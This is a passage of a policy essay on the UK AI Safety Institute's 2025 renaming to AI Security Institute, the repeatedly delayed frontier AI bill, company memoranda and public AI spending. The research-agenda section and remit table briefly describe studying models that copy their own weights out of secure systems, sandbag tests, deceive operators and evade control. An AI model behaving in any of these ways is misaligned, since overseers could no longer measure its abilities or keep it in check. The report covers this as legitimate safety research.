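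Clifford's best-known target was to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected each pound spent on AI chips to buy eight times as much computing by then, so the expansion would cost far less than twenty times as much. But he also assumed that AI's computing needs would keep growing fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold in five years. The target was generous by the standards of British public science but small compared with what the leading laboratories could expect to use, and Clifford acknowledged that Britain had to "run to stand still". Ministers, who had cancelled a £500 million expansion of the network five months earlier, accepted the target and promised a new supercomputer that would at least double the network's capacity. They had still not decided what to do about the Edinburgh machine, and Clifford urged them to do so quickly.

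Clifford also proposed the AI Growth Zones, which were to get planning permission and electricity sooner. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for the first zone, which was to start with 100 megawatts of capacity and grow to 500.

Clifford called the existing "pro-innovation" approach to regulation a strength that ministers should preserve. He wanted government departments to steer their regulators towards enabling safe AI innovation, and every regulator to publish a yearly report on how it had helped AI-driven growth. If that failed, he suggested a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and statutory power to license trials that overrode a sector's rules. Ministers accepted a weaker version of the reporting proposal and promised to request reports from regulators with significant AI activities. These proposals concerned products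 such as drones and driverless cars more than frontier models.

Clifford's last recommendation was for a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise "the UK's stake in frontier AI". It could invest in companies, help them find sites, data and staff, and introduce them to the security services. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies governed frontier AI. Clifford saw industrial strategy as a route to oversight, because a country with "national champions" would have a say in the values and safety of future systems. This is a serious argument, but a stake large enough to influence a company's release decisions would also give Britain a financial interest in the release.

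### What the plan said about the institute

Clifford dealt with the institute mainly in recommendation 23, where he told ministers to "continue to support and grow" it and to expand its research on testing models, on the foundations of AI safety and on society's resilience. He described it as the first safety institute to have tested frontier models before release, and as a growing source of international influence. Elsewhere he proposed more money for its grants to outside researchers and cited its recruiting success as an example for a new government headhunting service.

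He said little about the law. He called it "essential to act quickly to provide clarity" on how the government would regulate frontier models, but said a top priority of any such regulation should be to preserve the trust and collaboration that the institute had built up. That included the companies' trust, so their dislike of a particular clause could count as a reason to drop it.

The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) went further than his advice. In it, ministers promised to consult on legislation that would provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and protect people from the critical risks of the next generation of models. They also said they intended to make the institute a statutory body, and gave spring 2025 as the date for both. The growth programme therefore still formally included the frontier AI law in January 2025.

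In his launch speech, Starmer said that "the far bigger risk" was being left behind by countries that pursued AI, Civil Service World reported in *A 'restless and relentless' government*. The defence think tank RUSI argued in *Shifting the UK's AI Focus* that safety and security no longer featured prominently, a marked break with Sunak's policy. Four days after the launch, Hersey (2025) wrote in *UK's plan for AI-led change leaves regulatory future less clear* that safety and the associated legislation "seem to have taken a back seat".

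Some press reports went further. Jennings-Trace, in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, attributed to TechCrunch the claim that the "Plan for Change", released in January 2025, never mentioned "harm", "safety" or "threat". This mixes up two documents. The "Plan for Change" came out in December 2024 and covers the whole of government, including hospitals, policing and energy. It contains both "harm" and "threat", for instance in a national security promise to "prevent harm, deter and disrupt threats", and it lists rapid technological change among the causes of growing danger. It presents AI itself only as an opportunity.

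The January document was the Action Plan, which contains the Growth Zones that Jennings-Trace described. Clifford used the word "safety" repeatedly in it, and one section has "regulation, safety and assurance" in its title. The claim is therefore false of both documents, but the complaint behind it has some basis. Clifford wrote that government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI" but did not say what they were. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, which Sunak had discussed at length before Bletchley. RUSI's criticism that safety had lost its prominence is accurate.

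### How the bill slipped

In July 2024 Kyle promised that the consultation would open "shortly", and RPC expected it by the end of the year. It had not opened by then, and in January 2025 ministers promised it again. On 24 February Kyle (2025) told Parliament about the institute's new name and linked its work to both the Action Plan and the "Plan for Change", but did not mention the bill.

Around the same time, the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas and now did not expect it before the summer. The sources said the government wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. On his first day in office, Trump had revoked Biden's order on reporting safety tests, so a British law would no longer have had an American counterpart.

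Copyright then complicated the plan. In December 2024 the government proposed to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and in the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for them to an unrelated data bill. In June the Guardian reported that Kyle, who had originally planned a narrow AI bill, now planned a "comprehensive" one covering both AI safety and copyright. It would have to wait for the next King's Speech, perhaps in May 2026. Kyle left the department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall succeeded him.

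Two years after Labour's first King's Speech, Parliament had still passed no law on frontier AI. Ministers had meanwhile returned to the approach of the Conservative white paper of 2023. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, described the policy as regulating AI "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". Labour had promised a law because that approach was weak on general-purpose models.

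### The case for going ahead

Pressure on Labour to keep its promise grew as the bill was delayed. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had joined a call organised by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In 2026 the Commons business committee gave the campaign official support when it found that voluntary cooperation guaranteed neither access nor disclosure.

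Ritchie gave the fullest version of the argument from within Labour's camp in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, published in summer 2026, when Andy Burnham was expected to replace Starmer. Ritchie proposed a new regulator, separate from the institute, to enforce the Seoul commitments. Some dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, come from the model itself, and only its developer can remove them. He thought regulating at the model level would also lighten the burden on other businesses, since a regulator could ask a developer once to make its model hard to misuse instead of asking thousands of firms that build on it.

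He also doubted that voluntary access would last. A company that releases a model after the institute has told it about a previously unknown danger may be liable for negligence, so companies would have more reason to avoid testing as models became more dangerous. His prediction had not come true by mid-2026, when the largest laboratories were still submitting models, but this incentive could still lead companies to withdraw when testing matters most.

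Opponents of a law make a strong argument that if Britain refuses a model other countries use, it still suffers any pandemic or cyberattack the model makes possible, and it loses a tool for defending itself. Ritchie accepted that this holds where defence is easier than attack. He thought attack was easier with engineered viruses, so the tool would help less there. He also noted that Britain can prevent many other harms by refusing the model, such as sexual conversations with children. Ministers' fears depend on how companies would respond to a British rule, which he did not establish.

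In the polls Ritchie collected, 78% of the British public thought early in 2025 that the government should regulate AI. In December 89% wanted an independent AI regulator, and in 2026, 85% thought Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure. Even among the 16% most hopeful about AI, 79% agreed. These figures show that a law would meet little public resistance, but they are weaker evidence that voters would reward it. Ritchie conceded that AI was not yet a leading topic on the doorstep.

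The debate also concerned American control of the leading models. After Washington's restrictions in June 2026, Danny Kruger of Reform UK, a party to Labour's right, said the episode showed that Britain was "irrelevant to the big decisions about AI". Ritchie concluded that a regulator would give Britain something to bargain with. Ministers could instead conclude that a country so dependent on American companies should avoid provoking them.

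### Which reasons for the delay are on the record

Ministers said publicly that they wanted a narrow law, feared "over-regulation" and put growth first among the government's missions. These positions explain why the planned bill was modest, but not why they did not introduce it, because until January 2025 the same ministers were saying that the bill would help growth by giving companies certainty.

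The claim that they held it back to please Washington and keep Britain attractive to AI companies rests on anonymous sources. It is plausible, since the sources were in the governing party and the timing fits, but they are weaker evidence than Donelan's signed foreword of 2023, which openly gave the burden on business as a reason for not legislating. The claim also cannot explain the first delay. The consultation was already late before Trump took office, and Kyle's "shortly" had stretched to more than three months before Trump had even won the election. The simplest explanation for that period is that ministers announced a law before working out what to put in it, which is consistent with the empty briefing notes of July 2024.

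The copyright dispute and the government's difficulty in getting its data bill past the Lords are both on the public record. It is reasonable to infer that the dispute delayed the safety measures, because ministers reportedly planned to combine them with copyright. But combining them was the ministers' choice. They could have introduced a duty to submit models for testing without settling the copyright question, and they could have brought back the short bill at any time.

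At most, the evidence supports the view that the pursuit of growth made the law easy to postpone. Ministers had growth arguments both for and against it, and the companies were already giving the institute some access without it. No company is known to have asked for the delay. The institute kept its funding while the bill was delayed, but it did not get the statutory footing that ministers had said, in their reply to Clifford, they intended to give it.

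## February 2025: from Safety Institute to Security Institute

In early February 2025 ministers still planned to write the institute's testing into law. On the weekend of 8–9 February Kyle told The Times that legislation would require the leading laboratories to submit new models before release, and that he was confident Trump would not oppose it, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. By Friday 14 February Britain had declined to sign an international declaration on AI, and Kyle had replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name.

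### The declaration that Britain did not sign

The AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, met in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Its closing statement dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs, open models and energy. In the text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories promised to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration and make AI sustainable "for people and the planet". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but added no new ones and did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Canada, France, Japan and China were among the 58 countries that signed, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign.

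JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on the second day. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and insisted that AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and that American AI must not become a tool of censorship. In *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which America "cannot and will not accept". His examples were European rules on online content and personal data, not the testing of frontier models. But the law Kyle had described a few days earlier would have applied almost entirely to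 American companies.

A British government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, explained that ministers agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address harder questions about national security. The complaint about security fits the text, which omitted every severe risk the institute studied. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, but the government was objecting to what the text left out. Its complaint about governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted, was no more practical.

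Downing Street also said that the declaration did not reflect Britain's positions on "opportunity and security", as quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Ministers had put "opportunity" in the title of their AI growth plan a month earlier, so the pursuit of growth was apparently part of the official reason. No one in government identified a clause that threatened growth. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal because it doubted that the industry could keep environmental promises while meeting its need for energy, and because it wanted to keep working closely with American partners. The environmental explanation is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to sign a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit.

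The government denied that it had followed Washington. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman said, and the communities minister Alex Norris gave the same answer on Sky News, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* noted that American officials had reportedly objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive". The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain found the statement too weak while Vance objected to regulation. That may be accurate, but American influence remains possible, because Britain could have signed the statement and published its reservations if its only complaint was that the text was thin on security.

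In July a minister, answering a question from the Lords, repeated the official reasons almost word for word (Twycross, 2025). The minister added that the government was still "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", which would minimise burdens on business and had to "fit within a broader global approach to AI security". The United States was unlikely to join a global approach with binding rules, so this condition gave ministers another reason to wait.

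### The announcement in Munich

Three days after Vance's speech, Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. He began his speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*) with the economy, saying that AI would end a decade of slow growth, but only if government dealt with its risks. He described state-sponsored hackers who used AI to write malicious code, and criminals who had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials on a video call.

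Kyle said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counted as bias. They studied chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and how AI could undermine human control. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", a subject his government's growth plan had left out.

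Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, openly released or not. The government would share the results with allies but not discuss them in public. He had opened with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had recently startled the industry, and he praised American companies for their lead in taking security seriously. Finally, he assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". The institute had never had the power to create such a barrier, so his assurance mainly concerned future policy. He did not mention the law he had described to The Times.

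His department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the change to growth even more closely. The department said that national security, which it called "a key pillar" of the government's economic and social programme, and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach to responsible AI "from today". It argued that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence, which would increase the use of AI and so put more money in people's pockets. On the same day, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

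Ten days later, Kyle described the change more modestly in a written statement to Parliament headed "AI Security Institute". He wrote that national security would "continue to be a driving principle" and that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The original press release had presented the change as a new beginning, but in it Kyle had also said that the institute's work "won't change".

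### The remit before and after

Official documents allow a fairly exact check of that promise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the original remit in the institute's founding paper of November 2023, and the AI Safety Institute described its tests in February 2024. The new remit appears in Kyle's announcements and in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025 according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

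| Area | Remit in 2023–24 | Remit from February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A priority for testing | A priority, within "dual-use science"; details unpublished | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | A priority for testing | A priority for testing | Kept |
| Loss of control | Models' ability to deceive operators, copy themselves and adapt to human intervention | The same abilities, plus models' tendency to evade control | Kept and extended |
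| Safeguards | Attempts to break them | Attempts to break them, and work on better ones | Kept |
| Manipulation of people | Part of "societal impacts" | A separate area, "human influence" | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed | A new criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Added |
| Wider effects on society | Privacy, democracy, trust in institutions | Overreliance on AI, jobs, unstable markets, vital infrastructure | Changed |
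| Bias and discrimination | Listed, with published experiments | Excluded | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Excluded | Never present |

Dropping bias was a loss, because the institute had done original work on it. In one experiment, its researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, and varied the teenagers' sex or their parents' occupations. They then had a language model recommend careers in the role of a friend. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4%. For the same teenager with poorer parents, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The institute's staff had also repeated an academic study of stereotypes in image generators and found that the stereotypes persisted in newer models. They planned to expand this work.

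The institute had already moved away from that plan before the renaming. The model tests it published in 2024 concentrated on dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and did not cover bias. Kyle was right that security had come to dominate the institute's testing, but wrong to say that it always had. When Sunak's government launched the institute, it promised in a press release tests of all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

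Kyle's exclusion of freedom of speech changed nothing in practice, since neither earlier list of testing priorities had included it. The closest subjects on those lists were disinformation and AI's effects on democracy. The exclusion would have made more sense to an audience that suspected a safety institute of policing opinions.

The institute gained the criminal misuse team, which at first tested various models with a large set of requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing, and graded whether each model refused or gave substantial help. The department also presented work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the science arm of the Ministry of Defence, as part of the relaunch. But Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, that the institute's scientists "collaborate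 closely" with Dstl, which suggests that some of this work was already under way.

In the same letter of 24 February, Kyle told the committee that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its programme on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that a system is trustworthy. As he described them, neither involved testing frontier models for bias before release. Although the letter was about a new focus on security and crime, he also repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio chairs, that risks might come not only from malicious users "but from the models themselves".

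The research agenda supports what he said. The institute's staff planned to test whether models could copy their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of a secure system without detection. They also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The institute's new Alignment Team explained the reason in a post on the agenda, which concluded that no known technical measures would be reliable against systems more capable than artificial general intelligence. Another institute post, *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, was about misuse and loss of control.

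Some work on everyday life also continued under other names. The agenda introduced "societal resilience" as a new activity for 2025, with plans to track how widely people relied on AI and how it affected the labour market. It also included studies of whether people who take an AI model's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Those studies could address many of the same questions as the experiment on teenagers' careers, but the agenda did not propose comparing how models treat rich and poor users.

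Officials also changed the institute's stated mission. It was once to minimise surprise and is now to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, according to the AI Security Institute. Transformer reported that Politico had compared the old and new websites in February and found that officials had deleted references to "unequal outcomes" and changed the reason for testing models from "public accountability" to keeping the public "safe and secure". This last change matters for the institute's independence, because a body that tests for security can do its job by telling ministers and allies what it finds, without publishing the results as public accountability ought to require.

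### Too narrow, too military or better focused

The objections came mainly from people concerned with harms that AI already causes. Birtwistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that national security was an essential duty but said the government still needed to understand how AI affected inequality, jobs and the environment. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) that it was "simply incorrect" to leave transparency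 and bias out of efforts to make AI safe.

Birtwistle's argument about public trust is awkward for ministers, because they used the same argument for the institute. If people will adopt AI only when they trust it, a biased system that wrongly refuses someone a benefit could damage that trust as much as a distant threat from biological weapons. This is a reason for someone to work on bias, but it does not show that AISI was the right body to do so. A small team with access to unreleased models has a rare advantage in studying dangers that appear before release. Bias often depends on how an employer or a council uses a system, and regulators can study that use if they have the powers and staff.

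Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, worried about the AI Security Institute's closeness to defence. She welcomed signs that it might examine the use of frontier models in national security, since such models have cyber weaknesses and adversaries may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear these systems too early, and she wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". The February documents do not show the institute approving a military system, but its confidentiality rules would make it hard for outsiders to find out if it did.

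Of the accounts by people who worry mostly about catastrophic risks, Transformer's was the most favourable. It disputed the claim that Britain was abandoning work on such risks and called the change "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". It argued that trying to combine AI ethics and AI safety in one policy had made progress on safety harder, because opponents of one part could block the whole package. Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, said it continued to take seriously the risk of losing control of "AGI-like systems".

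The remit only partly supports this reading. It still covered loss of control, in more detail than before, and work on bias no longer competed with it for staff. But the institute also took on fraud and child sexual abuse images, which are grave crimes but not the catastrophic dangers Transformer meant. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the same announcement as a move beyond existential risks towards everyday crime. How much the new team diverted from frontier-risk work depends on its size and budget, which the department did not give in February.

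The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, objected for the opposite reason. ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) argued that the change achieved little because the institute's focus "has always been primarily on extreme risks". The think tank wanted ministers to turn the institute into an "AI Solutions Institute" that promoted good uses of AI. Ministers could have done so if they cared only about growth, but they kept a testing body, which they now justified partly by its contribution to growth.

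### Why ministers changed the name

The case that growth motivated the change rests on the press release and the speech. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* described the change, together with the refusal in Paris, as part of a plan to make AI "the engine of the UK economy". Kyle said that it would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". But the Starmer government linked almost every policy to growth, and Sunak had also promised jobs from safe AI when he founded the institute under its old name. Growth explains how ministers presented the decision better than why they made it. The exception is Kyle's assurance to companies that the institute would not obstruct their access to the market.

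American politics explains more of the wording. Three days earlier, Vance had attacked AI policy over bias and freedom of speech. Kyle distanced the institute from both, although it had never worked on freedom of speech. He praised companies explicitly as American and said nothing about compelling them to do anything. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets the Paris refusal and the new name together as alignment with Washington's new priorities. Transformer liked the result but called the renaming primarily an attempt to "suck up to Trump". Labour sources told the Guardian in the same period that ministers were delaying the AI bill for Trump's sake, which makes this explanation more credible.

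No minister has confirmed that American politics influenced the change of name, and Downing Street's denials concerned only the Paris declaration. Kyle probably did not decide in response to Vance's speech, because arranging a joint team with the Home Office would take longer than the three days between the speech and the announcement. But Trump's hostility to his predecessor's AI policy had been public for months, so ministers already knew about it. The institute also had a practical reason to care about American views. In its research agenda, it named the American government among the main recipients of its findings and said that it had adjusted its programme to "government and international priorities" as well as to changes in AI.

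Kyle gave a different explanation in an interview for the broadcaster ITN. According to Brooksl's report, he said that he had watched the institute at work since taking office and wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". This fits the tests published in 2024 and the institute's long connection with the security services, since the head of GCHQ had sat on its first advisory board. The change gave the Home Office a research partner and made the defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (the government's authority on computer security) more prominent. No public document shows that any of them asked for the new name.

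Some officials may have hoped that the word "security" would protect the institute's budget. The original funding promise had been conditional, and the Center for Data Innovation said the Paris summit had raised doubts about the institute's relevance. A minister looking for savings would find it harder to cut a national security body than one associated with the previous government's summit. But this is a guess, because the press release did not mention money for the institute and no official has given this reason on the record.

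The evidence suggests that the change was easy for the institute because its existing priorities let staff continue nearly all their work, and that the new administration in Washington made it attractive. The change was a loss for people who wanted the state to examine bias in frontier models.

### The American institute changes its name

Nearly four months later, on 3 June 2025, the American government similarly turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

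Commerce kept the core of the work. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Like the British institute, it would look for dangers in both foreign and domestic models, with particular attention to hidden weaknesses in systems from adversary countries. Chris MacKenzie of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) disagreed in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, and saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

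The two governments' documents differ most on loss of control. Kyle had called it catastrophic, and his institute started a research programme on it. Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and did not list loss of control among its examples. That focus favours risks that testers can already show, but loss of control may become easy to demonstrate only when little time is left to prevent it.

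Lutnick's department also told CAISI to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a duty with no British counterpart. British ministers were still promising a law on frontier models, and CAISI, the British institute's closest testing partner, now had instructions to resist such laws if Washington considered them burdensome.

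## 2025 to mid-2026: company agreements, public investment and conflicts of interest

The day before he announced the institute's new name in Munich, Peter Kyle signed a memorandum of understanding with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Over the next ten months his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), agreed similar memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute was already testing all three companies' models. Each memorandum covered that testing along with plans to use the company's products in public services and to bring more of its work to Britain.

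### Three memoranda

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Kyle and Amodei agreed to explore how AI tools could improve how people find government information and services online. They listed subjects for later work, including scientific research, support for start-ups and universities, and a secure supply chain for advanced AI and Britain's future infrastructure. Anthropic would also supply figures on how people use its models, to help officials follow AI's effects on the economy. In the only item that concerned the institute, the two sides agreed to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to reduce those risks so that Britain could enjoy the opportunities. They did not specify when the institute would get access to new models, or for how long. The UK government credited the agreement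 with Anthropic, an American company, to its new Sovereign AI unit.

OpenAI followed with an agreement on 21 July 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agreed to help find uses for advanced models across government and business, possibly in justice, defence and education. It would also look for ways to deliver the infrastructure in Clifford's growth plan, perhaps by joining the AI Growth Zones. The two sides agreed in general terms to improve the government's understanding of security risks, but introduced every practical step with the words "this may include". One possible step was a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute.

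Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and Demis Hassabis signed the third and most detailed memorandum, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which appeared on 11 December. Google DeepMind would explore a "Gemini for Government" product for departments and try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. British scientists would get priority access to its research tools, such as AlphaGenome. The institute would receive "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and more information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) presents the agreement on the company's behalf as a partnership in basic safety and security research. ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners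 with UK government to boost AI research* adds that the company would share proprietary data and ideas, and publish joint reports with the institute.

The wording on the institute grew firmer over those ten months. Anthropic would continue a collaboration, OpenAI might expand one, and Google DeepMind would provide "priority" access, which could mean seeing a model weeks before release or only being ahead of other outside researchers. All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so a company could break its promise to share models without breaking the law.

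### Customer, promoter and tester

The institute was a directorate of DSIT, so the minister who signed the memoranda was also responsible for the testers. DSIT also promoted the companies' investments and bought their products. OpenAI's models already ran several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant, when its memorandum appeared, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. One of these tools, Consult, sorts public responses to government consultations. After the February memorandum, DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which would start by helping people find work and training.

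This arrangement has some advantages for oversight. A company that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to cooperate with its testers, and a department about to offer a model to jobseekers needs to know the model's flaws. The institute might have obtained less by negotiating alone. The danger is that a damaging test result would embarrass the ministers who had announced the partnership, and they would have to decide how hard to press a company whose data centres they also wanted.

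Officials foresaw one such conflict and wrote in the Google DeepMind memorandum that neither side intended to do anything that could create "an organisational conflict of interest" in future procurement, and that taking part would neither help nor harm Google when it competed for contracts. These terms protect rival suppliers, but the memorandum has no equivalent protection for the testers, such as a rule that officials who negotiate investment must stay out of decisions about publishing test results.

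### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Ministers also tied testing to investment in the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The memorandum of understanding, published by the White House, sets out plans to cooperate on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The two governments intended to build AI infrastructure, promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". They also wanted the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, to work together on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff.

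The deal created no legal obligations and committed no money. It would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, so on paper its plan for closer cooperation between the two testing bodies depended on trade talks. The practical risk to that cooperation was smaller, because the institutes already had their own memorandum of April 2024.

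At the same time, American companies announced investments totalling £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The companies included Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of the total and Google £5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. OpenAI's part was Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) gives its planned size as 8,000 AI chips in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000.

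On 11 December, in its press release on the Google DeepMind memorandum, the government said the technology deal with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. Four days later Smout (2025), in *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*, reported for Reuters that Washington had suspended the deal because of concerns about Britain's digital regulation and food standards. The Chancellor had recently confirmed that Britain would keep its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax raises about £800 million a year from American technology companies, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. A British official told the Financial Times that the Americans negotiated "incredibly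 hard" but that Britain would stand its ground.

Talks resumed in February 2026, but in April OpenAI paused Stargate UK. The company said it would proceed when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence of a company linking investment in Britain to British rules. But Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported that the rules that worried OpenAI were mainly about copyright, and Bloomberg noted that the company was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing.

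By August the government was willing to reconsider the digital services tax after Trump threatened tariffs of 100% (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, Time). According to Politico, ministers would give up the tax only once an international replacement existed. In late October Kirkwood reported that there was still no agreement on the tax or online safety, and thought the deal's future was uncertain.

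None of these disputes was about testing frontier models, and the United States had endorsed the institute's work in the deal itself. But it had shown that it would suspend a technology agreement to change British laws that applied mostly to American companies. A law requiring laboratories to submit their models for testing would also have applied mostly to American companies, and ministers, who were still postponing such a law in 2026, had good reason to consider that risk.

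### The money side by side

The institute's money came from the budget for growth. In the 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury gave DSIT £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million (12%) of this was for the institute and up to £500 million was for the Sovereign AI Unit.

DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures in October. The institute had £66 million for 2025–26 and would receive £60 million in each of the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". This was a cash cut of 9% followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029–30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025–26 budget did. Of the nine organisations and programmes DSIT listed, only the institute and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes were due to finish the period with less cash than they started with. The budget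 of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Clifford chaired, would rise from £184 million to £400 million. DSIT described all these figures as a guide and kept the right to move money between programmes.

Ministers planned to spend considerably more on domestic AI companies and hardware. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. Of this, £500 million was to invest in British AI firms and £1.1 billion was for an AI hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip. DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that it had committed £1 billion to expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold.

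| Spending | Amount | Multiple of the institute's four-year budget |
|---|---|---|
| The institute, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million | 1 |
| Sovereign AI fund | Up to £500 million | 2.1 |
| AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | 4.6 |
| Sovereign AI in total | £1.6 billion | 6.7 |
| Expansion of the AI Research Resource | £1 billion | 4.2 |
| ARIA, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £1.22 billion | 5.1 |
| Private pledges made with the Tech Prosperity Deal | £31 billion | 129 |

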